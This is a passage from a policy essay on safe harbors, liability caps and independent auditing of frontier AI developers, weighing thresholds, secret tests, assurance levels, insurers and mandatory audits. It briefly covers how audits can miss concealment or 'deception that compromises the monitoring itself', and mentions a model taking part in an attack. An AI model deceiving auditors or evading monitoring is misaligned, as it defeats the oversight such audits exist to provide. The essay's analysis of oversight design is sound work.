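Ball suggests legislators could limit the full safe harbor to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. This is roughly the reverse of SB 3444, which protected developers only when the harm was enormous. A threshold would preserve the legal reason to look for the dangers that most worry advocates of safety testing, though only up to the amount a developer could pay.

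The drawback is that a damage threshold gives the parties something new to dispute. A developer facing a $510 million claim would spend heavily to show that the damage was $490 million, and Ball concedes that the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate damages before any lawsuit. Someone would also have to decide what counts as one incident. If a thousand criminals used the same weakness in a model to steal $1 million each, the harm would total $1 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

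A cap works differently, because the developer pays all damages up to a fixed amount. *Catastrophic Liability* cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a US nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry, as a model for drawing AI developers into voluntary certification. Suppose a certificate requiring level 1 capped damages for the $1,000 million accident in the worked example. A developer otherwise subject to full liability would still choose level 3 with a cap of $700 million, but would choose level 2 with a cap of $500 million and level 1 with a cap of $300 million. A high cap can therefore leave effort unchanged, while a low one has much the same effect as immunity. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless the state sets up a fund for them.

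The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence about participation than it looks, because nuclear plants need a federal license to operate. Their operators had to meet the government's safety rules whether or not Congress capped their liability.

#### Known risks

If an AI bill copied Utah's exception for known threats, a developer could not release a model it knew to be dangerous and then rely on its certificate. But the exception would give developers a reason not to look for dangers. A legislature could weaken that incentive by also withdrawing protection when a developer missed something that the required tests would have revealed if run properly. Developers would still be legally safer not knowing about dangers outside those tests.

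#### Expiry and new tests

Ball's certifiers would audit every year. Under the early version of SB 813, a certifier's own designation would have lasted three years, according to the Reason Foundation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes faster updates. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and would be downgraded when one of them changed materially.

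To keep auditing manageable, the paper has auditors set their schedule by what they are checking. They would examine management and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for behavior that can change from day to day. US regulators already place inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks for similar reasons. The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Accountants have rough rules for when an error in a company's books is large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on how much an AI model must change before it needs a new audit.

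Ball avoids part of this problem by choosing to certify companies rather than models. He notes that developers now update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of those models. A company's certificate can cover its practices, including how it tests unreleased models. But it provides less information about any particular model, which is what a court would want after an accident.

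#### Standards that move

A standard has to change to stay ahead of what developers already do. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a recognized security framework changes. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom who ran Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance* that the system worked best when officials could revise the rules after unforeseen problems, such as edible products. He expects predictions about AI to fail within six months.

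Frequent revision could also give developers a reason to hide better methods, as Houde suggested refrigerator makers might do. A certifier could weaken that motive by basing its revisions on its own research and on accidents instead of its clients' best results.

Secret tests can also keep developers from aiming at the minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures and run private tests in secure environments that the developer can't observe, and that developers promise not to train models on the test material. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in their tests and check later whether a model had been trained on it. A developer that didn't know the questions would have to prepare more broadly. Toyota would have had more reason to strengthen both sides of the RAV4 if it hadn't known which side the insurers would hit. But secrecy reduces some of the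 certainty that a safe harbor is supposed to provide, and a developer that failed a hidden test would want a way to appeal.

#### Graded assurance

A certificate with several grades could reward work beyond the minimum, as the "advanced safety standard" dropped from SB 813 was meant to do. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that standard had to include criteria for a system's safety, reliability, security and robustness in operation, and for its reasonably foreseeable risks.

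The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade how much confidence an audit deserves, rather than how far testing goes beyond the requirement. The paper calls its cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Length | Rough cost | What an audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
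| Moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

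The paper doesn't tie these levels to legal protection, but a legislature could. For example, a limited audit might count only as evidence, while a moderate one might earn a presumption of due care, which would give developers a reason to go further. The evidence from refrigerators suggests that firms would cluster at each step, so adding steps would put their stopping points closer together. A high assurance level also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because an auditor can be very confident that a developer follows a weak policy.

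### Making leniency less profitable

Ball lets developers choose their certifiers because he expects competition between certifiers to produce better and cheaper tests. Assigning certifiers removes that competition, but it also stops developers from shopping for a certifier, as it did in Gujarat. California's November report raised assignment as an option for AI. A combined system could have certifiers compete for licenses and for the right to take more assignments, with the commission judging their work.

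The supply of auditors limits every version. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that specialized non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. With so few organizations, assigning auditors by lottery would sometimes send a cybersecurity specialist to examine a biological risk. The paper therefore expects a lead auditor to hire specialists as subcontractors.

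#### Who pays

Having someone other than the client pay the auditor is easier than assigning the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in risky settings. It does not recommend one, because evidence beyond a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment is scarce. Financial auditors often have to keep any one client below 10 or 15 percent of their fees. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor would struggle to stay under such a limit.

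A pool would have to pay for running AI models as well as for salaries. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also did the work with a model from the same family that took part in the attack. An auditor in that position depends on the company it is investigating for both tools and access. The paper's levy would spread the expense over the industry, but someone would have to decide how much investigation is enough.

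#### Re-checks and published records

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the oversight body have a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. In AI, unlike in Gujarat, repeating an audit would mean showing a developer's secrets to a second organization. Re-checking a random sample would limit that exposure.

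Published records would let developers, customers and courts compare certifiers. An early version of SB 813 called for annual public reports from certifiers, according to the Reason Foundation, and the FTC now requires children's privacy programs to publish their member lists. California's new registry of AI auditors would be an obvious place to keep such records. CIO Dive reports that the registry will include standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

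For rare disasters, though, every certifier's record will look clean until one happens. A more useful record would list the faults outsiders found in models after certification. In her Cognitive Revolution interview, Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, says competing certifiers would have a reason to tell the government when a rival was doing poor work. That seems plausible if the government can judge such complaints, but each certifier would also have a reason to exaggerate.

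#### Making certifiers liable

Hadfield blames the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis on a combination of government-created demand, immunity from liability and a lack of oversight. A certifier that could be sued would have more to lose. French courts eventually made TÜV Rheinland pay for its failures at PIP, but so late that the threat was remote for the people doing the audits.

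Liability could also drive auditors away. If a limited audit paid $500,000 but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of being held responsible for a $1 billion accident, the expected cost would be $1 million, and a sensible auditor would refuse the riskiest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore supports a narrow safe harbor for auditors who follow established practice, but warns against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. Broad legal protection for developers would make that outcome much more likely.

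#### Insurers as certifiers

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct reason to judge risk accurately, which makes them attractive candidates to fund audits or even act as certifiers. But Weil and Arnold argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it. Full immunity would therefore remove this incentive, because an insurer with no claims to pay would lose nothing by approving a dangerous model. Insurers could still fill these roles under a cap or a threshold, or under a rule like the SAFETY Act's, which requires the seller to carry insurance up to the limit of its liability.

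Insurers also price risks from past losses, and there are no past losses from AI catastrophes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the uncertain risks of building frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, so if a law relied on insurance, developers might be unable to buy it.

### Checking more than the paperwork

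#### Outcomes

Regulators can avoid rewarding paperwork by measuring outcomes. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge each private body by the number of incidents involving its clients' models. Hadfield gives the example of a standard that requires state-of-the-art protection against helping someone with a high-school knowledge of chemistry build a biological weapon.

Counting incidents reveals little about the risk of rare catastrophes, and it gives certifiers a reason to discourage clients from reporting minor failures. Hadfield's standard can be tested before anyone is hurt, but someone still has to decide what the state of the art is. A certifier would be testing the model's refusals, so developers may again train for the test.

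#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry uses them, and *Catastrophic Liability* argues that they can be adapted to AI. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. It would support the claim with tests of what novices achieved with the model, then explain why the testers would have found the ability if it were there, and why its filters would still prevent misuse if the tests were wrong. An auditor can challenge each step, which isn't possible with a checklist that only records that the tests took place.

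The developer still writes the safety case, and it will naturally look for evidence that supports its argument. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A safety case can fail in the same way, so its value depends on whether someone capable checks it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors at the moderate level verify most or all of the developer's safety case, while those at the limited level take most of what the company tells them on trust.

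#### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what documents leave out. The staff at PIP who handled the industrial gel were in a much better position to expose it than TÜV's visiting auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for employees and bounties for those who report hidden training runs or stolen models. It also recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason.

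Bounties can uncover deliberate concealment, which audits at the lower levels can't. They can't reveal a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed, and they bring some false reports and leaks of sensitive material. They also give staff a reason to write less down, which would make an auditor's work harder.

#### Privilege for extra tests

A legal privilege, which keeps certain material out of court, could cover AI tests beyond those a certificate requires, so that developers wouldn't create evidence against themselves by running them. A 2005 federal law created a similar privilege for American hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analyses that hospitals prepare for federally listed patient safety organizations, though they can still get the patient's medical records.

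In the earlier example of the hidden flaw, a developer liable only for dangers it knew about preferred not to test. A privilege would let it test without adding to its liability. But it could also find the flaw, release the model anyway and keep the result secret, so victims could not prove that it knew. In that case, the test would not make the public any safer.

Privilege for the extra tests would deprive victims of the most important evidence of carelessness, and its defenders would have to show that the tests prevented enough harm to justify that loss. The objection is weaker if developers keep the privilege only if they promptly tell a regulator and repair the flaw, as some self-reporting schemes require. Lawmakers could also protect the analysis and leave the raw test records open to plaintiffs. California has taken the opposite approach to commissioned audits, since AB 1405 requires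 auditors to list a company's deficiencies.

### Getting developers to join

Most of these features make a certificate more demanding or less valuable. In a voluntary scheme, developers can respond by staying out.

In the worked example, a developer that expected to pay for 20 percent of the harm chose level 1, at a total cost of $17 million. Suppose a certificate required level 2 and halved the developer's damages. Joining would lower its cost to $16 million, but a moderate audit would use up that $1 million gain. Full immunity at level 2 would lower its cost to $12 million, so it could pay the auditor and still gain by moving up to level 2. But that immunity would also attract a developer that expected to pay for all the harm, which would then cut its effort from level 3 to level 2.

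Stricter terms don't remove the problem. A certificate that halved damages but required level 3 would attract the developer that feared the courts most, which was already at level 3, while the developer at level 1 would refuse it.

Legislators could instead increase the liability of developers who stay outside the safe harbor. Weil's strict liability would do this, and he makes the wider case for liability law in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. If developers expected to pay full damages, even a modest reduction would be very valuable to them, and legislators could demand more in return. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines strict liability and safe harbors in another way. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once would face strict liability, while safe harbors would encourage more limited and controllable systems. This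 rewards developers for what they build and doesn't try to reward extra testing. The line between the two kinds of system would be hard to enforce, because companies want systems that are strong in all three respects.

The Dispatch's critique points out that relying on the fear of lawsuits gives supporters of private governance a reason to oppose reforms that would make the courts work better. It also warns that governments would lose touch with the technology as private bodies took over, and a commission can't credibly threaten certifiers it is unable to judge.

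Freedman argues that linking certificates to lawsuits lets the market identify the real risks, because developers will pay for protection only where they think someone might sue. That may work for chatbots that harm their users, since courts are already hearing those cases. It works less well for harms that have never happened, because developers may expect that no court will reach them in time. Legislators most want extra tests for those harms.

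Governments and customers can also reward participation without limiting victims' rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defense. Ball thinks a quasi-official certificate may be very valuable to companies selling to regulated businesses. If he is right, developers might seek one without a safe harbor. But these rewards don't apply to a developer that sells nothing to governments or keeps its best models for internal use.

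*Frontier AI Auditing* takes no side on liability shields, and its dozens of listed authors include both Ball and Weil. It says the case for a shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model and the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented it even with best practices. That is narrower than Ball's proposal. It warns that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone worse off.

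### Requiring the tests and leaving liability alone

A legislature could avoid the problem of participation by requiring developers to pass independent audits, while still letting a victim argue that a careful developer would have done more. Hadfield's regulatory markets were also meant to be compulsory. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, she and Freedman present legal protection mainly as a way to get such a market started, because a government can't order every developer to hire a regulator when hardly any regulators exist.

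Combining a requirement with liability preserves the effect Shavell described, where firms that could do more harm than average go beyond the standard because they can still be sued. Courts have sometimes asked for more than an industry's normal practice. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat operator careless for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A safe harbor for customary practice would have protected the operator.

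Hadfield and Freedman have two replies. The first is that lawsuits come after the harm and only some victims can afford them, so it is better to settle in advance what care requires. But a mandatory audit can also do this without taking away the right to sue. The second is that companies hand rules imposed from above to the compliance department and carry on business as before. This is a serious objection to any fixed checklist, whether a certifier's or a state's. Both the certifier and the state would have to rely on the private tests and changing standards described above.

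Requiring audits also has drawbacks. It wouldn't resolve Ball's complaint about inconsistent juries, since developers would pay for the audits and still not know what a court would demand. Even weak auditors would be in heavy demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that asking for more auditing than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting, and that small firms might abandon products. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, which gives the profession some time to grow.

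Giving private bodies power may also raise a constitutional question. The Reason Foundation describes a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court found that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees brokers, had exceeded its powers by expelling a firm without enough government supervision. A certifier whose refusal could keep a model off the market might face the same challenge. The risk would be lower if the auditor only reported its findings and a government agency decided whether the model could go on the market.

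The plan also depends on state liability law surviving. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers, and that the norms of AI were too new for courts to apply. Weil replied that the moratorium would replace accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about new norms has some force while developers disagree about what good testing looks like. Compulsory audits would weaken it over time, because each published summary would show courts more of what careful developers do.
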